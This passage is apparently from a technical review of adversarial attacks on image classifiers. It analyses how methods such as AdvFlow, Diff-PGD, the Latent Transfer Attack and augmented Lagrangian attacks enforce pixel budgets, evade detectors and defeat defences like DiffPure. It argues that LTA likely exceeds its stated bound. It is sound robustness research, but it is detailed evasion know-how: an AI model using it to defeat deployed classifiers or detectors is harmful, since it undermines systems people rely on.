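The flow's main purpose is to make the attack harder to detect. The *AdvFlow* experiments used three detectors, which flag unusual patterns in a classifier's internal features. Each detector was trained on 10% of a mixture of clean, noisy and adversarial images and tested on the rest. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random non-adversarial one. Random guessing would give 50%.

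| Data and detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow, untrained flow | AdvFlow, trained flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LID | 78.69% | 84.39% | 57.59% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | 97.95% | 99.50% | 66.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Res-Flow | 97.90% | 99.40% | 67.03% |
| SVHN, LID | 57.70% | 58.92% | 61.11% |
| SVHN, Mahalanobis | 73.17% | 74.67% | 64.72% |
| SVHN, Res-Flow | 69.70% | 74.86% | 64.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the trained flow makes a large difference, and the results with an untrained flow show that the architecture alone doesn't explain it. On SVHN, the difference is smaller, and the LID detector detects AdvFlow's images slightly more easily than NATTACK's.

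Clipping doesn't erase the benefit, because the images had already been projected. But it weakens the claim by Dolatabadi and colleagues that the perturbations lie on the image manifold, the set of natural-looking images that the flow has learned. The flow can produce any image, including a clipped one, but the clipped image's code may be far from the codes the attack sampled.

Training the flow weakens the attack on undefended models. Against an Inception-v3 classifier on ImageNet, AdvFlow succeeded on 87.50% of images with a trained flow and 97.78% with random weights, compared with 95.06% for NATTACK. The untrained version also needed about half as many queries as NATTACK. A trained flow tends to produce changes that follow the structure of natural images, but an undefended classifier is often easier to fool with noise.

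On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the trained flow reached 57.20%, compared with 33.99% for NATTACK. For ImageNet, AdvFlow uses a form of difference decoding in which it shrinks the image to 64 × 64 pixels, searches at that size, enlarges the change and adds it to the original before projecting. Some of its lead over NATTACK may therefore come from the smooth, low-resolution changes rather than from what the flow has learned.

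The flow doesn't need the classifier's training data. With a flow trained on 9,000 other CIFAR-10 images, the success rates on all four CIFAR-10 models stayed within about one percentage point of the original results. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, they fell by at most 1.4 points. AdvFlow also doesn't need a source classifier, whereas TREMBA does.

### Shortening a step until it is feasible

Clipping pixels usually takes the image out of the decoder's range. Čermák and Adam stay inside it by projecting along a line in the representation. Their problem is the reverse of the usual one, since they fix the wrong answer and minimise the distance:

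minimise the distance between x′ and x over p,

subject to x′ = D₂(D₁(z₀) + p) and the classifier mislabelling x′.

D₁ and D₂ are the two halves of the decoder, and p is the change to the values passed between them. The search starts from a p that makes the classifier mislabel the image and takes gradient steps that reduce the distance. If a step restores the correct label, the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between the old and new points until it finds a mislabelled image.

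This halving differs from a true projection, which would find the nearest mislabelled point in any direction. It takes much less computation and never returns an infeasible point. Čermák and Adam prove that the halving always ends if the constraint is a continuous function of p. If the constraint's slope is also at most L, the number of halvings is at most log₂(L·d/τ), where d is the length of the attempted step and τ is the tolerance for stopping short of the boundary. They set the tolerance so wide that the algorithm accepts the first mislabelled point it reaches.

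With a pixel budget, the same method halves any step that breaks the bound. In the two-pixel example, a step from z = 0 to z = 0.4 breaks the bound, and halving it once gives the best feasible code, z = 0.2, with a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.30 for clipping.

When the code has many numbers, the search can also get stuck because a single pixel at its limit blocks every step that would push it further, even if all the other pixels have room to change. PGD avoids this by clipping that one pixel and letting the rest move. Čermák and Adam reduce the problem by first moving away from the boundary whenever the previous step had to be shortened. With a pixel budget, this would mean moving the code so that the largest pixel change shrinks.

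Their attack minimises the distance itself, so it needs no ε in advance. An attacker with a budget has to run it first and then count only the images that end up within ε. On MNIST, one version minimised the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. Its examples were closer to the originals by that measure than those of the C&W pixel attack but further away in ℓ2, so success under the Wasserstein distance does not imply success under an ℓ2 bound.

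### Frank–Wolfe steps

Frank–Wolfe methods avoid projection by moving towards a feasible point at each step. They find the point v of the feasible set that maximises g·v, where g is the gradient, and replace the perturbation δ with (1 − γ)δ + γv for some γ between 0 and 1. Norm balls are convex, so this average is always feasible. Under ℓ∞ the point v is ε·sign(g), under ℓ2 it is εg/‖g‖₂, and under ℓ1 it puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest gradient. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares these steps with PGD under ℓ1, where projection has no simple formula. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with a clean accuracy of 94.37%, ten Frank–Wolfe steps at ε = 64/255 reduced accuracy to 92.08% by changing about three pixel values per image, while PGD changed nearly 3,000 and reduced it only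 to 94.19%. Both attacks are weak at this budget. The paper's ten-step Frank–Wolfe accuracies for a vision transformer are identical to those for the ResNet-56, so they are probably a misprint. With a linear decoder, each step requires a linear programme instead of the quadratic one needed for projection. With a nonlinear decoder, the average of two feasible codes may decode to an infeasible image, so feasibility is no longer guaranteed.

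### Diffusion-guided PGD

An attacker can also keep the pixels as variables and place a generative model between them and the classifier. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Their attack, Diff-PGD, adds some noise to the current image, removes it with the diffusion model and computes the classifier's loss on the cleaned copy, S(x′). The update is

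x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(S(x′))) ),

with the gradient taken with respect to x′, through the whole cleaning process. The projection applies to x′, before the diffusion model, so ordinary clipping is exact and doesn't interfere with the gradient.

Diff-PGD returns an optimised image x′ and a cleaned copy S(x′). The optimised image satisfies the bound, but the cleaned copy may not, because the diffusion model changes the image further after the clip. Xue and colleagues describe the cleaned copy as the realistic one and use it in their example pictures, so their evidence of realism comes from images that may exceed the bound. An attacker who needs a realistic image within the bound would have to clip the cleaned copy and test it again.

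Xue and colleagues tested Diff-PGD's bounded image, optimised with ε = 16/255, and its cleaned copy against classifiers that first clean their input with a diffusion model. On ResNet-50, which they used to make the examples, the success rate was 35% for PGD, 88% for the bounded image and 72% for the cleaned copy. On four other networks with the same defence, PGD reached 17% to 26%, the bounded image 28% to 38% and the cleaned copy 36% or 37%. The defence used the same kind of cleaning procedure as the attack, though with more steps, so the attack had in effect been optimised against it. These results don't show how well the examples would survive a different kind of cleaning.

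The attack used about 20 GB of memory and took 10 seconds per image when it computed the gradient through three cleaning steps of the diffusion model. Xue and colleagues then treated the Jacobian of the cleaning process as a constant, which let them apply the gradient at the cleaned copy directly to x′, as a straight-through gradient for the whole diffusion model. This reduced memory use to about 4 GB and the time to 5 seconds per image, and the attack still fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at 16/255 and 98.8% at 8/255.

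The shortcut is plausible here because the cleaned copy is in the same pixel space as x′ and differs from it only slightly. The same reasoning supports using straight-through gradients for a clip that changes the image only a little. The shortcut can't replace the gradient through a VAE decoder, because the decoder takes a latent code as input and outputs an image.

### Recent attacks through diffusion models

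Other diffusion attacks do search over codes. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) lists Diff-PGD alongside DiffAttack, which changes the codes of a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a later attack that runs PGD on Stable Diffusion's codes. A projection applied to the codes limits how much the codes change, not how much the pixels change.

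*IDATA* (2026) is an "unrestricted" attack, so it sets no pixel budget. It changes the code partway through the diffusion process, removes the remaining noise and returns the VAE decoder's output without projecting it. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this type need memory roughly proportional to the number of steps they differentiate through.

*TRAIL* (2025) identifies keeping the image close to the original as one of the main difficulties for diffusion attacks, because repeated denoising can move it far away. Adding a pixel projection to such an attack would take one line of code, but it could remove much of the change that fools the classifier.

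## Fixed penalties for exceeding the bound

An attacker who doesn't want to clip the decoded image can subtract a penalty from the loss when pixels exceed their limits. The search then maximises

L(g(z)) − λP(z),

where P measures the excess and λ is the penalty's weight. The image stays in the decoder's range and any optimiser will work. But the finished image respects the bound only if the penalty is strong enough, which depends on its shape and its weight.

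### Hinge and squared penalties

The excess at pixel value i is

eᵢ = max(0, |g(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε),

which is zero for any change within the budget. A hinge penalty adds up the excesses, and a squared penalty adds up their squares. Some attacks take the average over all n pixel values instead of the sum, which divides the weight on each value by n.

Both penalties ignore changes within the budget, so the search can use all of it. A penalty on the norm itself discourages every change. Xiao, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) while training AdvGAN, a network that outputs a perturbation in one pass. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, a penalty on the perturbation's whole ℓ2 length gave a success rate of 86.2%, while a hinge penalty on only the part above a chosen length gave 91.1%. The full method, which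 also trains a second network to judge whether the images look real, reached 98.3%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports very poor results from penalising the ℓ∞ norm directly, because only the largest pixel change contributes to the penalty's gradient. Reducing that change makes another one the largest, so the search oscillates between them. A separate hinge penalty for each pixel reduces all the excessive changes at once.

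### Why a hinge can be exact and a squared penalty can't

The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* illustrates the hinge penalty by minimising x subject to x ≥ 1. The penalised objective is x + λ·max(0, 1 − x), whose slope is 1 − λ when x < 1. With λ = 2, decreasing x below 1 increases the objective, so the minimum is at x = 1. With λ = 0.5, the objective keeps falling as x decreases, so the search never stops.

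The penalty weight has to exceed the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the attacker would gain by loosening the limit. For problems with many limits, a theorem in the chapter shows that, under standard conditions, a constrained optimum is also a local optimum of the hinge-penalised problem whenever the weight exceeds the largest multiplier.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, gives a version for hinge penalties with unequal weights, in which each limit's weight must exceed that limit's multiplier. The result covers global optima but also requires the multipliers to bound the objective everywhere. An attack through a nonlinear decoder and classifier may not meet that condition.

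A squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so it doesn't counteract the loss until a pixel is already outside. The search settles where the slopes of the penalty and the loss cancel. If the penalty is summed over pixels, the remaining excess is roughly the bound's Lagrange multiplier divided by 2λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Doubling λ about halves the excess, but no finite weight removes it unless the bound wasn't restricting the attack. An attacker can compensate by starting the penalty slightly below ε.

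Both penalties can be awkward to optimise. A squared penalty with a large weight gives the objective much greater curvature across the limit than along it, which slows many optimisers. A hinge penalty has a kink at the limit, so a search with a fixed step size keeps jumping across the limit and may stop beyond it.

*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) compares linear and squared penalties in training a network to reconstruct and classify MNIST digits under constraints. For every squared-penalty setting but one, at least one linear setting achieved higher accuracy and satisfied more constraints. In the exception, the squared penalty did little to enforce the constraints. The experiment trains network weights rather than attacking images, but its results support the theoretical case for the hinge.

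Neither penalty can help if no latent code decodes to an image within the bound. The textbook chapter proves that a squared-penalty search can converge to an infeasible point where small moves no longer reduce the squared excess. This is a risk with a VAE that can't reproduce the original image within the bound.

### The two-pixel example with a penalty

In the two-pixel example, the loss is 0.5z + 2z² and the budget is 0.1. With the hinge averaged over the two pixels, the penalised objective for positive z is

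0.5z + 2z² − (λ/2)·[max(0, 0.5z − 0.1) + max(0, z² − 0.1)].

Between z = 0.2 and z ≈ 0.316, only the first pixel is over its limit, and the slope is 0.5 + 4z − 0.25λ. With λ = 4, this slope is positive, so the search continues past z = 0.2. Above z ≈ 0.316, the second pixel is over its limit too, and the slope becomes −0.5. So the search settles at z ≈ 0.316, where the first pixel has changed by 0.158, which is 0.058 over its limit.

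For z = 0.2 to be a local optimum, the slope just above it must be negative, which requires λ > 5.2. This agrees with the theorem, because the first pixel's multiplier is 2.6 and averaging over two pixels halves the weight on each.

| Penalty | Weight | Code z | Loss | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged hinge | 4 | 0.316 | 0.358 | 0.058 |
| Averaged hinge | 8 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Averaged square | 100 | 0.262 | 0.268 | 0.031 |
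| Averaged square | 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.0026 |
| Averaged square | 10,000 | 0.2005 | 0.181 | 0.0003 |

The loss of 0.358 in the first row is higher than the 0.30 that a pixel search can reach within the budget. An attack can therefore look stronger than PGD only because its penalty is too weak to keep it within the budget.

With a weight slightly above 5.2, the search can still end outside the bound. At λ = 6, both z = 0.2 and z ≈ 0.316 are local optima, and z ≈ 0.316, which is infeasible, has the higher objective. A search that takes small steps from z = 0 stops at 0.2, but a step past z = 0.25 leads to 0.316. The feasible code becomes the global optimum only when λ exceeds about 6.13. Below λ = 4, the objective has no maximum, because the loss eventually grows faster than the penalty.

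Even at λ = 8, where the optimum is exactly feasible, a search using plain gradient steps of size 0.01 can end with the first pixel up to 0.0065 over the bound. Each step raises the code by about 0.013 just below the limit and lowers it by about 0.007 just above, so the last step can take the code over the limit.

### Searching for the weight

The right weight depends on the image, the model and the decoder, so an attacker can rarely calculate it in advance. An early attack by Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly with different weights to find the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner made this search a central part of their attack, which minimises

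‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ),

where f is zero or negative once the model gives the chosen wrong label. Here the weight c applies to the attack term rather than the distance, so a small c corresponds to a large λ. They use 20 steps of binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds, with 10,000 Adam iterations for each value tried.

In their MNIST test, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but made larger changes. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

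Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack uses a hinge penalty on the amount by which each pixel's change exceeds a threshold τ, which starts at 1. If every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the previous solution. If it fails to find an adversarial example, it doubles c, the weight on the misclassification loss, and tries again. The penalty is summed over pixels, so the weight on each pixel doesn't shrink as the image grows.

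For a fixed budget, the attacker can look for the smallest λ that produces a feasible image. In the two-pixel example, λ = 4 is too low and λ = 8 is high enough, so the attacker would try 6 next. With a hinge penalty, the attacker does not need to find the threshold precisely, because every λ safely above it gives the same optimum.

These searches are slow. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) recommends fixing c when speed matters. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes an ℓ∞ version that tries 8 weights and 30 thresholds on MNIST, with up to 2,000 iterations for each pair, or up to 480,000 per image. The evaluation used only 100 images.

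A decoder makes each iteration slower. Shaar and colleagues report that their attack takes 38 seconds per image. At that speed, trying 20 penalty weights would take almost 13 minutes per image, or nearly nine days for 1,000 images on one processor.

A fixed weight that suits the first steps of the search can also be far too weak later, which is the main argument for adapting it during the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of one cross-entropy objective was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

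### The Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), published by Shaar and colleagues in March 2026, uses a fixed hinge penalty. It searches the codes of the frozen Stable Diffusion v1.5 VAE. Zheng had already chosen Stable Diffusion's VAE for an attack because its codes discard imperceptible detail while keeping an image's meaning.

LTA minimises

−E[CE(f(t(g(z))), y)] + λ · (1/n) Σ max(0, |g(z)ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε).

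CE is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the surrogate f assigns less probability to the correct label y. E is an average over random image transformations t. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Encode the original at 256 × 256 pixels to get the starting code z₀.
2. Decode the current code and make four randomly transformed copies. Each copy has a random size between 224 and 288 pixels, a random interpolation method and a crop near the centre, shifted by up to 8 pixels.
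3. Average the surrogate's loss over the four copies, add the penalty and update the code with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1.
4. After every tenth step, blur the change in the code, z − z₀, with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter of standard deviation 0.5.
5. After 150 steps, decode the code and return the image.

The random resizing and cropping prepare the perturbation for the different ways classifiers process their inputs. The blur removes small artefacts that build up in the code. The budget is 16/255 and the penalty weight is 10. The attack blurs the code every ten updates, including after the 150th and last, so no gradient step corrects the result of the final blur.

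Shaar and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images using each of three surrogate models and tested them on nine models. Their averages include the surrogate itself, on which LTA always succeeded. The table also gives the averages without the surrogate, calculated from the results for each model. The name in brackets is the best competing attack.

| Surrogate | LTA, all nine models | Best competitor | LTA, surrogate excluded | Best competitor |
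|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% (P2FA) | 88.7% | 82.2% (BFA) |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% (P2FA) | 91.5% | 89.4% (P2FA) |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% (ILPD) | 98.3% | 76.7% (ILPD) |

Excluding the surrogate changes the results little. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, LTA's lead again came entirely from the vision transformers, where it averaged 91.7% against 82.5% for the best competitor. P2FA did better than LTA on all four unseen convolutional networks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA had the highest success rate on every unseen model.

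### Results under defences and the user study

LTA also had the highest success rate under all five defences that Shaar and colleagues tested, including adversarial training. Three others, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, try to remove the perturbation before classification, using a trained denoiser, a self-supervised purifier and a diffusion model respectively. The fifth, randomised smoothing, combines predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Each cell gives LTA's success rate, then that of the best competing attack against that defence.

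| Defence | ResNet-50 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6% / 46.5% | 58.3% / 47.9% | 74.4% / 54.0% |
| HGD | 91.3% / 77.4% | 95.0% / 87.9% | 99.4% / 72.9% |
| NRP | 77.3% / 57.7% | 81.0% / 60.0% | 93.7% / 59.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 64.1% / 40.6% | 62.4% / 42.5% | 82.0% / 49.5% |
| DiffPure | 63.9% / 35.5% | 73.1% / 44.8% | 88.1% / 41.4% |

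Shaar and colleagues attribute these results to smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which are hard for a denoiser to separate from the image. The size of the perturbations may also explain the results. DiffAttack was always the strongest competing attack under adversarial training, randomised smoothing and DiffPure, and it also changes images more than the pixel attacks do.

In a user study, eight participants looked at one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. Participants judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, compared with 57.0% for DiffAttack, 19.2% for the pixel attack GI-FGSM, 19.0% for LTA and 11.5% for P2FA. Shaar and colleagues describe the study as only a rough indication because it was so small. It also had no group of unattacked reconstructions, so it can't separate the visible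 effect of the attack from that of the VAE.

### Does LTA stay within 16/255?

Any image within the 16/255 budget has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, but LTA's average was 22.26 dB with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 21.99 dB with ResNet-152 and 18.75 dB with VGG-16. With each surrogate, at least some images must therefore have exceeded the budget in at least one pixel.

This is inferred from average image quality, since Shaar and colleagues give no ℓ∞ measurements. It assumes that they used the standard definition of PSNR and compared the finished image with the original photograph. The comparison was almost certainly with the photograph, because the paper gives a finite PSNR for unattacked reconstructions, and comparing a reconstruction with itself would give an infinite one. The inference also assumes that both images were resized in the same way, since resizing only one would add an error that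 the attack didn't cause. Rounding to whole pixel steps can't explain the gap, because an extra half step would lower the minimum PSNR only to 23.78 dB.

The averages also give a minimum for the share of images over the budget, since PSNR can't be negative for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the reported figures are averages of each image's PSNR, at least 7% of the ResNet-50 images and 22% of the VGG-16 images must exceed the budget. The true shares are probably much higher, because these minimums assume that every image over the budget has all its values changed from black to white or the reverse.

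An average PSNR of 22.26 dB corresponds to an RMSE of about 19.7/255. If the changes followed a normal distribution with that RMSE, about 42% of pixel values would exceed the limit. For VGG-16, the RMSE is about 29.4/255, almost twice the limit. Shaar and colleagues suggest that perturbations made on VGG-16 transfer well because its features are simple and generic, but these perturbations were also the largest.

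The ablation, which adds LTA's components in different combinations, shows how little the penalty contributes. All these results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Components | Average success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 25.98 dB |
| Code search | 96.8% | 19.87 dB |
| Code search + penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB |
| Code search + transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 dB |
| Code search + transformations + penalty | 98.2% | 19.76 dB |
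| Code search + smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB |
| Code search + smoothing + penalty | 81.9% | 23.09 dB |
| Code search + transformations + smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 dB |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 dB |

Adding the penalty to a plain code search raises the PSNR by only 0.37 dB, which reduces the RMSE from about 25.9/255 to 24.8/255. Smoothing limits the perturbation far more, raising the PSNR by 2.5 to 3.1 dB depending on the other components. Smoothing also lowers the success rate. When Shaar and colleagues increased the filter's standard deviation from 0.3 to 1.2, average success fell from 97.8% to 82.3%.

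They interpret the penalty's small effect as a gain in image quality that hardly restricts the attack. But a bound is supposed to restrict the attack, so a smaller budget should reduce the success rate. In their test, average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They conclude that attacks with smaller budgets can transfer about as well. A more likely explanation is that the penalty doesn't enforce the smaller budgets, since even an average reconstruction has an RMSE of 12.8/255, which exceeds both 4/255 and 8/255.

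### Why a weight of 10 is so weak

A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Because LTA averages the hinge over all of them, the penalty's pull on one value over its limit is

10 / 196,608 ≈ 0.00005

per unit of pixel change, however large the excess. By the exactness conditions in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, this figure, rather than 10, has to exceed the value's multiplier. The pulls from different pixels add up when they pass back through the decoder, but so do the pulls from the classifier's loss.

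If every pixel value changed by 32/255, twice the budget, the penalty would be only 10 × 16/255, or about 0.63. Cross-entropy rises by the same amount when the probability of the correct label falls by a little less than half. For normally distributed changes with LTA's average RMSE, the penalty would be about 0.18, and a fall of one-sixth in that probability would offset it.

The cross-entropy loss also keeps rewarding larger changes after the surrogate has misclassified the image. In Carlini and Wagner's objective, the misclassification term stops improving once the wrong label leads by a chosen margin, and then only the distance term affects the search. A transfer attack needs some margin on the surrogate, but capping that margin would let even a weak penalty pull the image back towards the budget. Adam doesn't change the balance between loss and penalty, because it rescales their combined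 gradient.

The grid of weights in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* gives a rough comparison. Its attack sums the hinge and puts the weight c on the classifier's term, so the equivalent weight for a hinge averaged over n input values is n/c. This ranges from about 31 to 30,720 on CIFAR-10 and from about 39 to 7,840 on MNIST, all above LTA's weight of 10. The objectives and models differ, so the comparison doesn't give the right weight for LTA, but it suggests trying much larger ones.

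### Soft penalties and hard limits

Shaar and colleagues object to clipping the code. They also argue that clipping the image and re-encoding it wouldn't preserve the code's structure. Both objections are sound, but neither applies if the attacker clips only the finished image.

The classifier receives pixels, so the code doesn't have to match the clipped image, and *AdvFlow* never re-encodes it. Even an attack that relies on a penalty can clip its final image. In the two-pixel example, clipping the infeasible result from λ = 4 gives (0.6, 0.6), with a loss of 0.30 instead of 0.358.

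The drawbacks of clipping don't justify leaving it out when an attack claims an ℓ∞ budget. Clipping takes the image out of the decoder's range and may add the kind of sharp detail that LTA tries to avoid. With LTA's current settings, it would also remove a large part of the perturbation, reducing the RMSE from 19.7/255 to about 12.3/255 if the changes were normally distributed. How well the clipped images would transfer is unknown. These are good reasons to use a stronger penalty during the search, so that the final clip has less to remove.

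A penalty, unlike a clip inside the loss, lets pixels over their limits contribute to the gradient, so the search can bring them back within those limits. An attacker can guide the search with the penalty and also clip to guarantee the bound. Shaar and colleagues list stricter enforcement of the constraint as future work.

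## Penalty weights that adapt during the search

LTA keeps its penalty weight at 10 for all 150 steps, however far the image exceeds the norm bound. An attacker can instead raise the weight while the image violates the bound and lower it while the image is within the bound. A weight adjusted this way is a Lagrange multiplier. The best-known search over latent codes that uses one reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, although its bound was loose enough for the attack to change what some images show.

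### Two updates per step

Let c(z) = ‖g(z) − x‖ − ε, which is negative inside the bound and positive outside it. The Lagrangian is

L(g(z)) − λc(z), with λ ≥ 0,

and the attacker alternates between two updates:

z ← z + α·∇[L(g(z)) − λc(z)]

λ ← max(0, λ + β·c(z))

The first update increases the Lagrangian with the multiplier λ fixed. The second raises λ in proportion to how far the perturbation exceeds the norm bound, or lowers it in proportion to how far the perturbation falls below the bound. If both updates converge, either the image lies exactly on the bound or λ is zero, in which case the bound was not restricting the attack. The attacker doesn't have to guess the penalty weight, and λ can grow if the classifier's gradient grows during the search.

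The term −λc(z) favours images closer to the original even inside the bound, where a hinge penalty is zero. An ℓ2 bound needs only one multiplier, but an ℓ∞ bound needs a pair for each pixel value, because a single multiplier on the largest change would cause the oscillation that Carlini and Wagner found when they penalised the ℓ∞ norm directly.

### Why the plain Lagrangian fails in the two-pixel example

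Near the best feasible code, z = 0.2, only the first pixel is at its limit, so c(z) = 0.5z − 0.1 and the Lagrangian is

0.5z + 2z² − λ(0.5z − 0.1).

The Lagrangian's slope in z is 0.5 + 4z − 0.5λ. At the best feasible code, z = 0.2, the slope is zero when λ = 2.6, which is the first pixel's multiplier from the section on fixed penalties. But this point is a minimum of the Lagrangian in z, because the loss has a curvature of 4 and the constraint term is linear. With λ = 2.6, the slope is 0.04 at z = 0.21 and −0.04 at z = 0.19, so gradient ascent moves away from 0.2 on both sides.

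Updating λ doesn't solve the problem. Near z = 0.2 and λ = 2.6, the two updates form a linear system whose eigenvalues (the rates at which small deviations grow or shrink per step) add up to 4α, which is positive for any step size, so at least one deviation must grow. If β is more than 16 times α, the code swings back and forth across 0.2, further each time. With a smaller β, it moves steadily away from 0.2. Adding a second multiplier for the second pixel makes no difference near z = 0.2, because that pixel is strictly inside its bound there and its multiplier falls to zero.

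The plain method can work when the Lagrangian curves downwards around the solution, and the form of the bound affects this curvature. With a linear decoder, the ℓ2 distance grows linearly as the perturbation lengthens, so it adds no curvature in that direction, but the squared distance does.

### Adding a quadratic term

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty with weight ρ:

L(g(z)) − λc(z) − ½ρc(z)².

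In the example, the new term changes the curvature from 4 to 4 − 0.25ρ. Once ρ exceeds 16, the curvature is negative and z = 0.2 is a maximum. Because the bound is an inequality, the formula uses max(c(z), −λ/ρ) in place of c(z), so both terms stop affecting the search when the image is well inside the bound.

The usual procedure finds the best code z for the current multiplier λ, replaces λ with max(0, λ + ρc(z)), and repeats. The table shows this for ρ = 100, starting from λ = 0.

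| Round | Multiplier | Code z | First pixel's change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.1310 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 0.188 | 0.0941 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 0.202 | 0.1011 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 0.1996 | 0.0998 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.2001 | 0.1000 | 0.180 |

The first round gives the same code as the averaged squared penalty with a weight of 100. By the fifth round the excess is about 0.00004, compared with 0.0003 for the squared penalty alone at a weight of 10,000. The excess is not exactly zero, so the finished image needs to be checked and perhaps slightly repaired.

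Each round of this procedure multiplies the error in λ by −4/(0.25ρ − 4), so the error shrinks only if the weight ρ is above 32. If ρ is between 16 and 32, the attacker has to move λ by less than the full amount, or update z and λ together in small steps. With a real decoder the attacker doesn't know the curvature, so a common approach is to start with a moderate ρ and increase it whenever the excess stops falling.

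A simpler option is to keep raising the weight of a hinge penalty while any pixel exceeds its limit. In the example, the averaged hinge with a weight of 4 leaves the search at z ≈ 0.316. When the weight passes about 7.1, the slope is negative all the way down to z = 0.2, and the search returns to the best feasible code. Returning takes a larger weight than the 5.2 needed to hold the search at 0.2. However, the weight can only rise, because the excess is never negative.

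### Constrained attacks on tabular data

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty et al., 2025) uses the augmented Lagrangian for tabular data, where an altered record must obey rules that link its features. For example, a loan application must keep a plausible debt-to-income ratio, and a network traffic record must keep consistent packet counts. Each rule has the form hⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ, where hⱼ can be any differentiable function. The attack looks for the δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that satisfies every rule and changes the classifier's prediction.

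Misclassification counts as one more constraint with its own multiplier. Each constraint also has its own penalty weight, so an attacker can enforce some constraints more strictly than others. Nishad and colleagues explain the benefit of the quadratic term in the same way as the calculation above, but for many variables. For each constraint, the term adds curvature ρ∇h∇hᵀ along the direction that crosses the constraint's limit. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the constraint is 0.5, so the added curvature is 0.25ρ. They also point out that, with the multipliers, moderate penalty weights can be enough to satisfy the constraints.

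The main version of the attack, CAPX, computes a single "universal" perturbation for many records of the same class, and a second version treats each record separately. An attack counts as successful only if the altered record fools the classifier and satisfies every rule. On loan, network, medical and industrial-control data, CAPX's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method. It was also at least 45 times faster than the most efficient earlier approach.

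CAPX changes the features directly, without a decoder. But it only needs the constraints to be differentiable, so an attacker could use it to search over latent codes by treating the upper and lower limits on each decoded pixel value as constraints. For an ℓ∞ bound on a 256 × 256 colour image, that would require 393,216 multipliers, two for each pixel value.

Rony, Granger and colleagues had already used the augmented Lagrangian to attack image classifiers in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their attack also minimises the distance and treats misclassification as the constraint, so it does not need ε to be set in advance.

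### A bound on learned features

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi's Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), reverses this report's main problem by changing pixels under a bound on a learned representation. The bound limits the distance between a neural network's internal activations for the original and altered images. This distance is meant to follow human perception more closely than a pixel norm does.

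Simple clipping cannot project an image onto a bound on the change in activations, because the set of images with similar activations has no convenient shape in pixel space. The attack therefore penalises any distance beyond the bound and adjusts the penalty weight until the image satisfies it. Satisfying a bound on a representation does not guarantee a small change in pixels.

### How Defense-GAN works

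Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on clean images and placed its generator, G, in front of a classifier. The defence handles each incoming image x as follows:

1. Draw several random codes, usually 10.
2. From each one, take 200 gradient steps to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Give the classifier the generated image closest to x, instead of x itself.

Too many gradient steps weaken the defence, because the search then starts to reproduce the adversarial noise as well.

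Samangouei and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers against three white-box attacks. Accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with their defence, and between 1.7% and 33.1% without it. *The Robust Manifold Defense* gives the claimed accuracy as 96%.

They also suggested flagging any image that lies far from its generated copy. A search over latent codes should be able to evade this test, because the generator can reproduce its own images exactly.

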